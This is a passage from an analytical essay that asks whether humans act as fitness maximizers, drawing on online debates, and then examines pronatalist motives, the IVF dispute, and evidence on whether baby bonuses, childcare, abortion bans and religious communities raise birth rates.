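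The second offer is to be killed and replaced by something that uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Almost no deal would be better for a fitness maximizer, but most people would be horrified by it. Soares says he would gladly accept a similar bargain if the replacement pursued what he would value after full reflection, partly because he would expect it to bring him back soon. So he objects to the offer mainly because he doesn't value the spread of his genes enough, not because he would die.

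Martin Randall, a commenter, replied that a secret fitness maximizer would turn down the first offer too. People who admit they would give up beauty for their genes sound strange and unattractive, and could lose partners and allies. Randall added that nobody lies perfectly, so a maximizer might do best to believe the lie. Another commenter, Alex Flint, thought people could still learn something by asking themselves the question in private. But if selection favours self-deception, private reflection may not help much.

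Randall is right that people's answers can't settle whether they are trying to maximize their fitness. Their behavior is better evidence, and few men donate sperm. Hidden motives can't explain this, because a man who secretly wanted to maximize his fitness could donate and say he was doing it to help childless couples.

### Tekofsky's case that some people are maximizers

Shoshannah Tekofsky disagreed with Soares. She knew people, most of them women, who made every major life decision with the number and quality of their children in mind. Some chose partners for their health and parenting ability, and some gave up careers that would have made having a family difficult. She thought humans were mediocre fitness maximizers in an environment that was changing too fast for them.

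In an essay now titled *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, Tekofsky argued that people reject Soares's first offer because it involves frightening brain surgery and because beauty helps them regulate their moods, which is itself good for fitness. She proposed gentler versions, including a pill that makes you crave exactly the foods your body needs. In another, a genie has found you a perfect partner, who will die horribly if ever exposed to fine art. Tekofsky expected most single people to want to meet the partner.

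These versions don't distinguish between wanting fitness and wanting other things. One commenter said he would take the food pill to lose weight and live a longer, more pleasant life, and that having more children hadn't crossed his mind. Most people who wanted to meet the genie's partner would presumably be hoping for love. Tekofsky herself turned down Soares's second offer, and noticed at that point that they might mean different things by "maximizer".

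Rob Bensinger suggested a sharper test, which separates the number of descendants from their quality of life. People in richer countries tend to have fewer children, so the way to have the most grandchildren might be to raise many poor children with few options. A fitness maximizer would seriously consider this. If parents who want a large family are revolted by the idea, they care about their children's happiness for its own sake. Tekofsky answered that poor parents do tend to have more children, and that richer ones may overestimate how much investing in each child will increase their number of descendants. That could explain why some parents choose the wrong strategy for maximizing fitness, but it doesn't explain why the idea revolts them.

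Tekofsky withdrew her claim after several people objected to it. Someone had mentioned the fertility doctors, and a reply that another commenter attributes to Gwern said they fell far short of maximizing their fitness. According to the reply, none of them had lobbied or bribed colleagues to use only his sperm, and none appeared to have spent any money on having more offspring, though a doctor with a few million dollars could simply have paid for a dozen surrogate births. Tekofsky said this reply was one of those that changed her mind. She had assumed surrogacy was illegal almost everywhere, which would make hiring many surrogates riskier than swapping samples at a clinic.

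Another objection concerned Tekofsky's first pregnancy, when she began to feel that she was part of an organism spanning generations and that her own survival mattered less than her bloodline's. A commenter replied that a fitness maximizer would already have cared this way, though less strongly, about her cousins (relatedness 1/8) and their children (1/16) before she was pregnant. Because the feeling arrived with her own child, it looked more like a drive to care for one's children than a calculation about genes.

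### Searching for more

The same commenter proposed a better criterion for optimizing than choosing the best available option, which no human can do reliably. By this criterion, someone optimizes for a thing if they search inventively, and in an open-ended way, for ways to get much more of it. Parents will stop a rock from hitting their child and may eagerly take a chance to have another, but they mostly don't try to invent new ways to spread their genes.

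The commenter thinks such a search may have taken our ancestors too much mental effort to be worthwhile, which would explain why selection didn't produce people who do it. Mental effort isn't a good excuse today, because it doesn't take much imagination to think of donating sperm. A man who did search would come up with stranger plans. Another commenter imagined him donating under a dozen false identities, each with a different ancestry to appeal to different women, and breaking into laboratories to replace other men's samples with his own.

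A person can also try to maximize fitness and do it badly. The same commenter imagined a man of average intelligence who has unprotected sex with a different woman every night because he wants as many children as possible. He then learns that he would have more if he saved his sperm for a clinic. If he immediately gives up sex, he was trying to maximize all along and just didn't know how. The commenter doubted that any of the men famous for having many children would do that. If they wouldn't, they want some mixture of pleasure and children.

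We can apply this test to less extreme people by asking which discoveries would change their plans. An infertile couple will change clinics, countries or drugs if they learn that doing so would improve their chances of having a child. But few couples would save less for their own children if they learned that the money would give them more nieces and nephews. Shigeta and Xu searched more widely and wanted far more children, but they seem to have looked only for ways to have children who would belong to their families. If Meijer was telling the truth, he would have been glad to hear of a way to help the same parents without using his sperm, which would be useless to someone maximizing fitness.

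Pasha Kamyshev, who also commented on Soares's essay, thinks most people act like satisficers, who stop once a result is good enough. This is a fairly good description of people who want two children. But a satisficer for fitness would count nieces and donor children toward the total, which people who want children rarely do. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant describes the wish for surviving offspring as a direct motive that competes with many less direct ones, such as the wish to make great art. The wish for children can be much stronger in some people than in others.

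Tekofsky's original observation holds if it is about degrees. Some people do give children priority over careers, money and romance, and plan carefully to have more children. Their planning probably raises their fitness, even if they would refuse both of Soares's offers. If their children do equally well, a mother of four passes on twice as many copies of her genes as a mother of two, and selection acts on that difference. Both mothers look like failures only against a benchmark of 100 donor children, where they reach 4% and 2% of what a man could achieve.

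## What are pronatalists trying to increase?

The parents Tekofsky had in mind were planning their own families. Pronatalists also want strangers to have more children, although a stranger's child doesn't spread a pronatalist's genes. Their reasons range from obeying God to protecting the value of investments. Some would rather have fewer births than more through IVF.

### The movement in 2025 and 2026

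Many pronatalists meet at the Natal Conference, or NatalCon, in Austin, Texas. About a hundred people came to the first in December 2023. About 200 came to the second in March 2025, which sold out at $1,000 a ticket, according to Kearns (2025). The Institute for Family Studies' *The Pro-Baby Coalition of the Far Right* describes the crowd as a mix of far-right online personalities, traditionalist Christians and people from Silicon Valley. *“NatalCon” and the Contradictions of the Pronatalist Right* (2025), published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, concludes that they had no plausible plan for raising birth rates by much.

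The best-known pronatalist is Elon Musk, who had 13 children when KTTZ (2025) broadcast his warning that "humanity is dying". In *Make America Fertile Again*, Elizabeth Nolan Brown (2025) lists several supporters of the cause in the White House, including Vice President J. D. Vance, who once advocated taxing childlessness. President Trump predicted that he would become known as "the fertilization president", and in July 2025 he signed a law that puts $1,000 into a savings account for each baby born from 2025 to 2028.

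Two American groups do much of the detailed work on pronatalist policy. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published its plan *Saving America by Saving the Family* in January 2026 (Severino, Richards and colleagues, 2026). The plan would give married parents a tax credit of $17,670 for each newborn, and 25% more for each child after the second. The Institute for Family Studies runs a Pronatalism Initiative under the demographer Lyman Stone.

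Catherine Pakaluk, an economist with eight children who spoke at the 2025 conference, told Brown that it is "hardly fair" to call this a movement. She sees two divisions in it. The first is between technology enthusiasts, who want to engineer more births, and traditionalists, who welcome whatever children come within a lifelong marriage. The second is between nationalists, who want "only our type of babies", and those who want more people of every kind.

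### Children as a duty or a gift

Quiverfull, a conservative Protestant movement, takes its name from Psalm 127, which compares children to arrows and calls a man blessed if his quiver is full of them. Its followers reject birth control and leave family size to God. Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews follow the command in Genesis to "be fruitful and multiply". In Jewish law a man meets the basic requirement with one son and one daughter, though rabbis have encouraged couples to have more. The Catholic Church forbids contraception but lets couples with serious reasons space their children by timing sex, and its catechism calls a child a gift, not something anyone is owed.

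These are rules about how to live, and a person who follows them may have twelve children or none. An infertile Quiverfull couple who never use contraception have done what their faith asks, although their fitness is zero. A Catholic who fathers a hundred children through a sperm bank has high fitness but has broken his Church's rules.

Believers also tend to insist that children are ends in themselves. Emma Waters of the Heritage Foundation complains in *Pro-Natalism Is Not Enough* (Waters, 2024) that "mere pro-natalists" treat children and their mothers as a means to save the nation or the economy. She agrees that more babies would help with pensions and military readiness, but thinks this must not be the main reason to have them.

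### The nation and the economy

Severino and colleagues, who include Waters, try to hold both positions. They call children "divine gifts", but also say that a state that fails to preserve the family soon fails to preserve itself. They note that 54 of the 56 signers of the Declaration of Independence married and had 337 children between them. *Techno-Natalism* (Willy and Faria, 2025) treats population as a source of national power, and new reproductive technology as a way for countries to get more of it.

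The economic argument starts from debt. Kevin Dolan, a father of six, told the first NatalCon that the value of every financial asset depends on growth, so long-term population decline makes the present economy "the bubble of all bubbles", according to a report quoted in Hot Air's *Wut?* (2024). Malcolm and Simone Collins, who are married and run the Pronatalist Foundation, make a similar case in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Why are birth rates plummeting?* (2023), using South Korea as their example. At 0.7 children per woman, each generation is 35% as large as the last, so 100 Koreans would have about 4 great-grandchildren (100 × 0.35³).

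Debt makes such a decline more painful. Suppose a city spends half its revenue on pensions and loan repayments. If a smaller population cuts its revenue by 30%, the money for everything else falls from 50% to 20% of the original revenue, a drop of 60%.

The argument that pensions need more taxpayers treats children as a means, and it has nothing to do with the speaker's own genes, because anyone's child can pay taxes. So can immigrants. Hannah Cox, a libertarian writer whom Brown interviewed, thinks a falling birth rate is fine in a free market with free movement of people. The Collinses reply that the supply of immigrants will shrink, because Latin America's birth rate has also fallen below the replacement rate of about 2.1 children per woman. That is a good reply in the long run, but a nationalist who worries about pensions and also wants to keep young immigrants out must care about something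 besides pensions.

### The survival of a culture

The Collinses worry most about cultures dying out. They expect the world's population to shrink eventually and do not object to that in itself, but they fear a future with perhaps five dominant cultures. In an interview with RNZ (2023), they said that xenophobia was the attitude most closely linked to high fertility, and that conservative groups were replacing progressive ones.

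They also use the word "fitness" in an unusual way. On Clearer Thinking, Malcolm Collins defined it as the number of surviving offspring "that stayed in the same culture". This definition excludes a son who leaves his parents' religion, though a biologist would count him the same as one who stays.

One of Malcolm's favourite calculations, reported in Students for Life's *Meet Pronatalists* (2023), illustrates the difference. If he and each of his descendants have eight children, the eleventh generation will outnumber everyone now alive. The arithmetic is right, since 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion. If the descendants always married outsiders, each member of that generation would carry on average 1/2,048 of Malcolm's genes. Together they would carry as much of his DNA as 4.2 million complete copies of his genome, which would be a great evolutionary success. But no single descendant would be noticeably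 like him, whereas a culture can be passed on whole to every child.

A culture can also fail to pass from parents to children. If 80% of a couple's eight children left the culture, the two parents would have 1.6 cultural successors, and the culture would shrink while their genes multiplied fourfold. The journalist Sarah Jones, quoted in The Week's *Pronatalists stir controversy in era of falling birth rates*, calls the Collins children "pawns in a social movement" and predicts that they will develop minds of their own. In their talk at the first NatalCon, Collins and Collins (2023) advised parents to warn children about rival ideas in advance and to make their culture pleasant enough to stay in. They cited the Amish as a model because young Amish can try life outside and mostly come back.

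### More good lives

The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso want the future population to be larger than they expect, regardless of who the parents are. In *After the Spike* (2025), they argue that people worldwide will probably choose to have too few children to replace themselves, and that a stable population would be better than a shrinking one. According to UT Austin's *Making the Case for People*, they admit that nobody yet knows how to stabilize the population, and they do not demand huge families.

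They have two main reasons. First, people produce ideas, and one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. A vaccine takes the same research whether it protects a million people or a billion. Progress would therefore depend on population size even if everyone were equally clever, as they write in a passage quoted on Goodreads' *After the Spike Quotes*. Second, they think good lives are valuable in themselves, so a world with more of them is better, other things being equal. Longtermists, who give great weight to people who may live in the far future, often agree. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that happy lives are worth adding and that a shrinking population could halt technological progress.

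A critic in *Debate depopulation matters* objects that doubling the population would also double the number of people with depression, from 280 million to 560 million, and the number of suicides. Spears and Geruso can accept that more people means more suffering and still think most lives contain more good than bad. The dispute is about whether the good in some lives can make up for misery in others. Spears and Geruso are also defending a stable population, not a doubled one.

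On this view, a child is valuable both because its own life matters and because it may have useful ideas. It doesn't matter whether the child is related to the person making the argument.

### The families people want

The Institute for Family Studies' *Pronatalism Initiative* bases its case on the number of children people say they want. On average, Americans want more than two but have fewer. The institute says that everyone who wants children should be able to have them, and that it does not want to engineer birth rates.

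But it also says that "there should be more babies", which is a different aim. Suppose the number of children Americans want fell to 1.6, the number they are now having. The gap would close without any extra births, which would satisfy someone who cared only about people's wishes but alarm someone who wanted more babies.

### Concern about genes

The Drift contrasts religious conservatives, who put the nuclear family first, with technology-minded pronatalists, who believe in "the primacy of their own genes". Simone Collins, who belongs to the second group, has said that people drawn to pronatalism see having children as the path to immortality, according to Students for Life. But the parents in this group mostly buy embryo screening, which may give them a healthier or cleverer child but not one with more of their genes.

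Other pronatalists worry about the genes of the whole population. Brown describes some who fear that other races or immigrants are "outbreeding" white or native-born Americans. They care about ancestry, but hardly any of the births they hope for would be to their own relatives.

Three cases help to tell these aims apart:

| Aim | A stranger has another child | A young immigrant family arrives | Your own child leaves your culture |
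|---|---|---|---|
| Religious duty | Meets the stranger's duty, not yours | Irrelevant | You have still met the duty to have children |
| National strength | Good, if the child is a citizen | Nationalists disagree | Little changes |
| Pensions and growth | Good | Good | Little changes |
| Survival of a culture | Good only within the culture | Good only if they join | A loss |
| More good lives | Good | Adds no lives, but may improve some | Little changes |
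| Families people want | Good, if the parents wanted it | Irrelevant | Little changes |
| Spreading your own genes | Slightly bad | Slightly bad | Little changes |

### How a campaign for births can cost the campaigner

A stranger's child slightly lowers your fitness because selection acts on shares of the next generation. Suppose Musk's campaigning raised everyone else's births by 10% and left his own family at 13. His children's share of their generation would fall to 1/1.1, or 91%, of what it would otherwise have been, the same loss as if he had had 1.2 fewer children. For a parent of two, the loss would be equivalent to having 0.18 fewer children.

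Pronatalist campaigning can increase the campaigner's own fitness in a few circumstances. It may persuade the campaigner's sister to have another child, who would be related to the campaigner by 1/4, or win a subsidy that lets the campaigner have another child. It might also prevent a collapse that would hit the campaigner's descendants especially hard. Otherwise, a person planning for maximum fitness would have a large family and encourage everyone else to stay childless.

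The Collinses have noticed this advantage. They said at NatalCon that as fertility falls, the few groups that keep having children will make up a large part of future humanity. But they spent much of the same talk advising rival groups on how to survive too.

### The dispute over IVF

People who wanted only to increase births would welcome IVF, because it adds some. Technology-minded pronatalists welcome it even for fertile couples. Orchid, a company founded in 2021, sequences each embryo's whole genome and tests for hundreds of diseases and risk factors. Patrick Brown, a conservative family-policy analyst, told The Washington Times (2025) that Musk's side of the coalition is enthusiastic about choosing embryos by predicted IQ, and that this is its biggest disagreement with religious conservatives.

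Many religious conservatives also object to IVF itself, because it often leaves embryos that the patients never use. In its *RRM IVF Memo* (2025), the anti-abortion group Live Action titles a section "IVF Kills Human Beings" and puts the number of frozen embryos in the United States at over a million. The Southern Baptist Convention voted in 2024 to oppose IVF because of the destruction of embryos, according to PRRI's *Embryo Personhood's IVF Problem*. In June 2026 the Texas Republican Party added a plank against "destructive practices, such as IVF and commercial surrogacy" to its platform, as Pennacchia (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Rebrands Frozen Embryos As 'Children Who Already Exist'*.

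Some Christians look for a compromise. The Skippers, a couple interviewed by Christianity Today, used IVF but limited the number of embryos so that none would be left over. Others arrange for another family to "adopt" spare embryos. A federal programme has promoted this since 2002, and its 2026 funding notice describes the embryos as "children who already exist" (Cromer, 2026, *Embryo personhood, once on the margins of abortion debates*).

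To see what these choices do to the number of births, take a couple under 35 who cannot conceive without IVF, and suppose that each embryo has the UK's 38% chance of leading to a birth:

| What the couple does | Expected births | Embryos left over |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses IVF | 0 | 0 |
| Makes two embryos and transfers both | 0.76 | 0 |
| Makes eight, stops after two births and discards the rest | 1.85 | 3.1 |
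| Makes eight, stops after two births and gives the rest to other couples | 3.04 | 0 |

The last option produces the most births, though some of the other couples might have had a child anyway. It also discards no embryos, which should satisfy people who object only to discarding them. According to Daily Citizen's *No, Funding IVF Won’t Help the Nation’s Population Problem*, the Baptist theologian Albert Mohler objects to IVF even when the parents use every embryo, because it creates life outside the physical union of husband and wife. Severino and colleagues reject a "babies-at-all-costs mentality" for a related reason. They believe every child has a right to grow up with a married mother and father.

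Opponents of IVF also make arguments about the number of births, which makes the test less conclusive. Live Action claims that treating the underlying causes of infertility works as well as IVF, in which case rejecting IVF would not reduce births. The Institute for Family Studies' *5 Things President Trump's Executive Order on IVF Gets Wrong* argues that subsidies change which children are born and when, without raising the birth rate. That is a reason not to subsidize IVF to get more births, but it doesn't justify forbidding the treatment.

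Severino and colleagues imagine the government paying $1 million to every couple who marry and have a child. They think this would "surely lead to more babies" in the short run, but they reject it, partly because people would have children for the money. The technology camp also cares about more than the number of births, since screening embryos mainly changes which child is born. Both camps want more births, but each chooses according to its own idea of a good birth.

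### Criticisms and replies

Feminist critics argue that pronatalism burdens women for the sake of other people's goals. In *Why pronatalism won't reverse birth-rate decline*, Otchere (2026) writes that the powerful have long relied on women's "reproductive labor" to supply workers, consumers and taxpayers. In *The Heritage Foundation’s Troubling “Pro-Natalist” Agenda*, Kim (2026) objects that Heritage blames feminism for low fertility and proposes solutions hostile to women. Brown adds that men seem to escape blame, although Pakaluk has met many wives who want another child but whose husbands don't.

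The Collinses answer that they want to make motherhood more rewarding before frightened governments force it on women. In *After the Spike* (Penguin, 2025), Spears and Geruso argue that the population can stabilize only if women keep their reproductive rights and society shares more of the work of care. Judging by these replies, neither pair wants coercion, but some of their allies might. Pakaluk says that wherever she speaks, somebody asks whether women should stop going to college.

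Environmental critics think governments should welcome lower fertility. *The most appropriate response to falling birthrates?* (Otchere, 2026) presents the case of Nandita Bajaj, who wants to expand women's choices and redesign economies so that they no longer need growing populations. Spears and Geruso reply that depopulation will not solve climate change. World population will not peak for decades, and emissions would have to fall long before a decline in numbers could help much. Their argument is weaker for farmland and wildlife, because a smaller population could still make a large difference to both a century from now.

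The third charge is eugenics. *Have More Babies than You Can Afford* (2026), a post by the abortion-rights group Reproaction, accuses conservative pronatalists of wanting only white Christian babies. Pronatalism has served eugenics before. Prospect notes that Nazi Germany urged women it considered racially pure to have as many children as possible. Malcolm Collins says that white Christians have some of the most resilient birth rates, so they are not the ones he fears will disappear. This is a fair defence of his own position, but it does not clear the nationalists Pakaluk describes.

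Defenders of embryo screening say it differs from historical eugenics because parents, not the state, make the choice. Noor Siddiqui, Orchid's founder, calls it a matter of parental freedom. Simone Collins says she isn't eliminating people, only choosing within "my own genetic pool". Neither reply can persuade someone who believes an embryo is already a child. The US Catholic bishops warn in USCCB (2025) that the mere risk of a condition such as diabetes may become "a death sentence" for some embryos.

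## Do pronatalist policies and communities produce more children?

Governments try to raise birth rates mainly with money, while religious communities rely mainly on duty, praise and example. According to *How Religion Mediates the Fertility Response to Maternity Benefits* (Brainerd and Malkova, 2025), governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spent 2.3% of GDP on such policies in 2019. The effect of this spending is hard to measure, because a policy can raise births for several years without anyone ending up with more children.

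### Earlier births and extra births

Governments and newspapers usually quote the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she had children at that year's rate for women of that age. Suppose every woman in a country has two children, one at 28 and one at 31, so the rate is 2. The government then offers a bonus for babies born next year only, and one woman in ten has her second child a year early to get it. Next year's rate is 2.1, because some 30-year-olds give birth as well as all the 28- and 31-year-olds. The year after, the rate is 1.9 because those women have already had their second child, though every woman still ends up with two children.

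Demographers call a change in when people have children a tempo effect, and a change in how many they have a quantum effect. Tempo effects can also make fertility look too low. If mothers' average age rises by *r* years every year, some births that would have happened this year happen later, and a common correction is

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{total fertility rate}}{1 - r}$$

With a measured rate of 1.5 and *r* = 0.1, the adjusted rate is 1.67. In *Fertility Trends in Georgia*, Keshelava and Surguladze (2026) apply this correction to the country of Georgia and often get a higher rate than the official one. They warn that the correction depends on assumptions about how women delay births and doesn't measure how many children women eventually have.

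Completed fertility does measure that, and timing can't distort it, because it counts women's children only once their reproductive years are over. But the results take decades, since a woman who was 25 when a policy began in 2020 won't be 45 until 2040. Most evaluations therefore look at births in the first few years, and some later turn out to have measured a change in timing. When Canada reformed its family allowances in the 1970s, births rose for a while, but the economists Parent and Wang concluded in 2007 that women had not had more children in the long run.

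### What a baby bonus buys

Quebec introduced its Allowance for Newborn Children in 1988. At its most generous, it paid C$500 for a first child, C$1,000 for a second and C$8,000 for each later one. In *Québec's Baby Bonus* (2002), the economist Kevin Milligan compared births in Quebec with births in the rest of Canada, which had no such bonus, and attributed a 12% increase to the allowance. He estimated that each extra child cost the public more than C$15,000.

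That is far more than most parents received, because a government can't pay only the parents it persuades. If the average bonus is *b* and births rise by a proportion *g*, then

$$\text{cost per extra birth} = \frac{b\,(1 + g)}{g}$$

If births rise by 12%, the government pays 112 bonuses for 12 extra births, or 9.3 bonuses per extra birth. If they rise by 2%, it pays 51 per extra birth.

Researchers disagree about how much of Quebec's increase lasted. The economist Young-Il Albert Kim found little permanent effect. Malak, Rahman and Yip, in *Baby Bonus, anyone?*, examined completed fertility and found both a temporary and a permanent effect. The bonus had a strong effect on third and later births, for which it was largest, and affected middle-income families more than rich or poor ones. The rise in completed fertility is good evidence that some of the children were extra, because a change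 in timing alone would not have raised it. Quebec ended the bonus in 1997, and its fertility rate was about 1.3 in 2024.

Australia began paying A$3,000 for every baby in 2004. *Did Australia's Baby Bonus Increase the Fertility Rate?* (Drago et al., 2011) followed the same households before and after the bonus began and found a modest rise in births, at a cost of at least A$126,000 per extra birth. By the formula above, a A$3,000 payment would cost about that much if it raised births by 2.4%. Quebec probably got more for its money because it concentrated its bonus on third and later children, whom fewer parents would have had anyway. Australia has since abolished its bonus, and its fertility rate fell to 1.48 in 2024.

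In a 2020 review of the research, the demographer Lyman Stone concluded that benefits worth 10% of a household's annual income raise births by between 0.5% and 4.1%. For a family earning $80,000, the benefit would be $8,000, and each extra birth would cost between about $200,000 and $1.6 million. Most of this money goes to parents who would have had the child anyway, though it may still help them.

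### Childcare

Childcare may have a more lasting effect than cash. In *Can Policies Stall the Fertility Fall?*, Bergsvik, Fauske and Hart (2021) reviewed 35 studies with experimental or near-experimental designs and concluded that more childcare raises completed fertility, while the effects of cash are mostly temporary. The Quebec result is a partial exception.

Norway expanded childcare faster in some areas than in others. Rindfuss and colleagues (2010) compared these areas in *Child-Care Availability and Fertility in Norway* and estimated that going from no childcare places to enough for 60% of preschool children leads the average woman to have 0.5 to 0.7 more children. That is much larger than any credible estimate for a bonus. Germany's expansion of childcare for children under three had a smaller effect. In *Children of a (Policy) Revolution*, Bauernschuster, Hener and Rainer (2016)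 found that places for another 10% of these children raised births by about 3%, with no sign that parents had only changed when they had children.

Neither country has kept its fertility up. Norway's rate fell from almost 2 children per woman in 2009 to 1.44 in 2024, although by then nearly all Norwegian children over one could get a nursery place. Germany's rate in 2024 was 1.35. Both rates might have been even lower without childcare. But people can use a nursery place only after deciding to have a child, and much of the recent decline in rich countries comes from people who have no children.

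### Hungary and South Korea

Hungary has one of the world's most ambitious programmes. It offers young married couples a loan that the state writes off if they have three children, and since 2020 it has exempted mothers of four or more from income tax for life. The government extended the exemption to mothers of three in October 2025 and began phasing it in for mothers of two in January 2026.

Hungary's fertility rate rose from about 1.2 in 2011 to 1.6 in 2021, which the government's supporters often credit to its pronatalist policies. However, Czechia's rate rose by the same amount over that decade, from 1.4 to 1.8, without lifetime tax exemptions. Both countries were recovering from a recession, and women who had delayed having children were now having them. Both rates have since dropped. Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Babyboom ist vorbei* (2026) reports that Hungary's is heading back toward its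 level in the early 2010s. It was 1.29 in the first ten months of 2026, down from 1.31 a year earlier (Gaál, 2026, *Births Fall 3.5% in Hungary as Natural Population Decline Slows*).

It is too early to judge the newest exemptions, since most babies born in those ten months were conceived before the first of them took effect. The older measures may have kept the rate from falling further, but they probably did not produce most of the rise, because the rate fell again while they were still in force.

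South Korea has spent over $200 billion since 2006 trying to raise fertility, but the rate fell from 1.1 to 0.72 in 2023. It then rose to 0.8 in 2025 (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026) and 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026. Births in the first nine months of 2026 were 14.3% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth for that period since records began in 1981 (The Korea Times, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record*, 2026).

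South Korea's statistics ministry attributes the rise in births to more marriages, more people in their thirties and more positive attitudes toward having children. The larger number of people in their thirties can't explain most of the increase, because the fertility rate, which adjusts for the number of women at each age, rose by about 11% in a year. Timing could explain much of it, since the pandemic delayed many weddings, few Koreans have children outside marriage, and the average age of women giving birth in 2025 was already 33.8. According to Edaily's *출생아 25개월 연속 증가…합계출산율 0.9명 턱밑* (2026), first children born to people in their thirties are leading the recovery, but it is too soon to tell a lasting change from the effect of the recent marriages.

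Marriage registrations in September 2026 were 11.7% lower than a year earlier, which the ministry attributed to a holiday and the government's announcement that newlyweds would get financial support from the following year. Some couples apparently delayed the paperwork to qualify for the money, like the woman in the example who has her second child early for a bonus. Even if the recovery lasts, a fertility rate of 0.9 would make each generation less than half the size of the one before.

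### Romania's abortion ban

In October 1966, Romania's communist government tried to force up the birth rate by banning abortion, then the main method of birth control, for nearly all women under 45 with fewer than four children. The fertility rate almost doubled, from 1.9 children per woman in 1966 to 3.7 in 1967, because many women were already pregnant when the ban began and modern contraceptives were very hard to get.

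Then women found ways around the ban, including illegal abortions. The fertility rate fell to 2.9 by 1970 and to a little above 2 by the early 1980s, even though the state tightened the rules and had doctors examine women at work for signs of pregnancy. Unsafe abortions killed about 10,000 women by the usual estimate. In 1989 Romania had the highest maternal death rate in Europe, at around 160 per 100,000 births. A new government legalized abortion that December, and maternal deaths roughly halved within a year.

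However, Pop-Eleches (2010), in *The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education, and Fertility*, estimated that women who spent most of their reproductive years under the ban had about 0.5 more children on average than they otherwise would have. This effect is larger than that of any baby bonus, and the state achieved it by preventing women from carrying out their own plans.

### The Amish, the Haredim and secular Israelis

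Some religious communities have far higher fertility than any modern state has achieved through policy. Amish women in the United States have six or seven children on average, and Haredi women in Israel have about 6.5. In both communities, roughly 85% of children stay as adults.

Selection could exaggerate these figures, because people who don't want a large family have a reason to leave. But too few leave to explain the gap. If 85 of every 100 people raised in such a community stayed and had 6.5 children each, while the other 15 left and had two each, the average for everyone raised there would be 0.85 × 6.5 + 0.15 × 2 = 5.8, still more than three times the American average. Few outsiders join the Amish, so converts who already wanted large families can't inflate the figures much.

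Belief is harder to separate from the way of life that goes with it. Amish children leave school at about 14, can soon work on a farm or in a workshop, and marry young. Relatives and neighbours help with babies. A couple in Chicago who adopted Amish beliefs about children, but kept their jobs and their flat, would probably have fewer than six children. Money evidently matters in these communities too, despite their sense of religious duty. Haredi fertility fell by about one child per woman in the few years after Israel cut child allowances in 2003, though other things were also changing, including more Haredi women taking jobs.

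Secular Israelis are a more useful comparison for other rich countries, because they are well educated, use contraception and feel no religious duty to have children. *Israel's Exceptional Fertility* (Weinreb, Chernichovsky and Brill, 2018) puts the combined fertility rate of secular and self-described "traditional but not religious" Jewish women above 2.2, higher than the national rate of any other OECD country. Secular women alone average about two children. Free IVF can account for only a little of this. More likely explanations are that Israelis in nearly all groups expect to have at least two children, and that grandparents tend to live nearby and help. But nobody has isolated the effect of that expectation, and another government would not know how to create it.

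### The patriarch's godchildren

Georgia came close to an experiment on religious influence on births. In late 2007 Ilia II, patriarch of the Georgian Orthodox Church, promised to baptize and become godfather to every third or later child born to married Orthodox parents. About 94% of Georgians named him as the most trusted man in the country (Lanchava, *Does Religious Activity Affect Childbearing Decisions?*, 2014). Annual births rose from about 49,000 in 2007 to 57,000 in 2008 and 63,000 in 2009 (ISET Economist Blog, *Did the Patriarch Cause a Baby Boom in Georgia?*, 2014).

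The most favourable evaluation, summarized by Keshelava and Surguladze, is by Chung, Deopa, Saxena and Stone, who also reviewed baby bonuses. Chung and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the offer by using a weighted mix of other countries whose fertility had followed a similar path to Georgia's until 2007. Georgia's fertility rate rose about 0.3 children per woman, or 17% to 20%, above this estimate, which may amount to 30,000 to 40,000 extra births from 2008 to 2013. They also found in survey data that births rose among married Orthodox women compared with women the offer did not cover.

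Lanchava used another survey and got a different result. He compared Orthodox families with families from religious minorities, mostly Armenians and Azerbaijanis, before and after the offer. Among families that already had two children, the yearly chance of having another rose after the offer, but it rose 1.2 percentage points less for Orthodox families than for the others (standard error 1 point). The offer's true effect could therefore plausibly range from a reduction of about 3 points to an increase of just under 1. Chung and colleagues report an 80% increase in third births among married Orthodox women. In Lanchava's sample, where the yearly chance of another child averaged 2.4%, an increase of that size would be 1.9 points, well outside his range.

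His study also has weaknesses. It included only 258 minority families with two or more children, and their birth rates had already diverged from those of Orthodox families before 2007. He adjusted for that by assuming that each group's birth rate would have kept changing at a constant pace, which could hide a real effect.

The two studies also leave other explanations open. Georgia's economy grew by about 10% a year in 2006 and 2007, and the head of its civil registry credited the boom for the births. Registration was also improving, and the patriarch's offer applied only to registered children. Some couples may have had a planned third child sooner.

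Most of the increase also seems to have come from children whom the offer did not cover. Chung and colleagues estimate that married Orthodox women's yearly chance of giving birth rose by 3.5 percentage points, but their chance of having a third child rose by only 0.8. The offer might have led couples to have a first child sooner in order to reach a third, but prosperity would also raise first births. The pattern after 2009 fits the patriarch's influence better. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *In Georgia, a Religiously-Inspired Baby Boom?*, births of every order rose in 2008 and 2009, but only third births kept rising after that. The offer probably led to some extra third children, though fewer than the headline estimate implies.

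Georgians were also unusually receptive to Patriarch Ilia's call for larger families. In surveys between 2010 and 2019, about half named three children as the ideal number, and another fifth named four or more. Despite these ideals, the fertility rate has been falling since 2016. Sputnik Georgia, a Russian state outlet, reports in *პატრიარქ შიო მესამის ნათლული კიდევ 700 ბავშვი გახდა* (2026) that Ilia's successor, Shio III, gained another 700 godchildren in November 2026. Yet its *Смертность в Грузии продолжает превышать рождаемость* (2026) reports that deaths still exceed births everywhere except Tbilisi and Adjara. Keshelava and Surguladze blame later marriage, costly childcare and low maternity pay, as well as a one-third fall in the number of women of childbearing age since the mid-1990s.

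### Money and shared values together

At Quebec's cost per extra birth, 30,000 extra births would have cost C$450 million, while the patriarch's offer cost the Georgian state almost nothing. Such comparisons are weak evidence that shared values affect births much more than money does, because they compare the effects of a whole upbringing, and sometimes a whole economy, with those of a single payment, and because people partly choose which values to live by.

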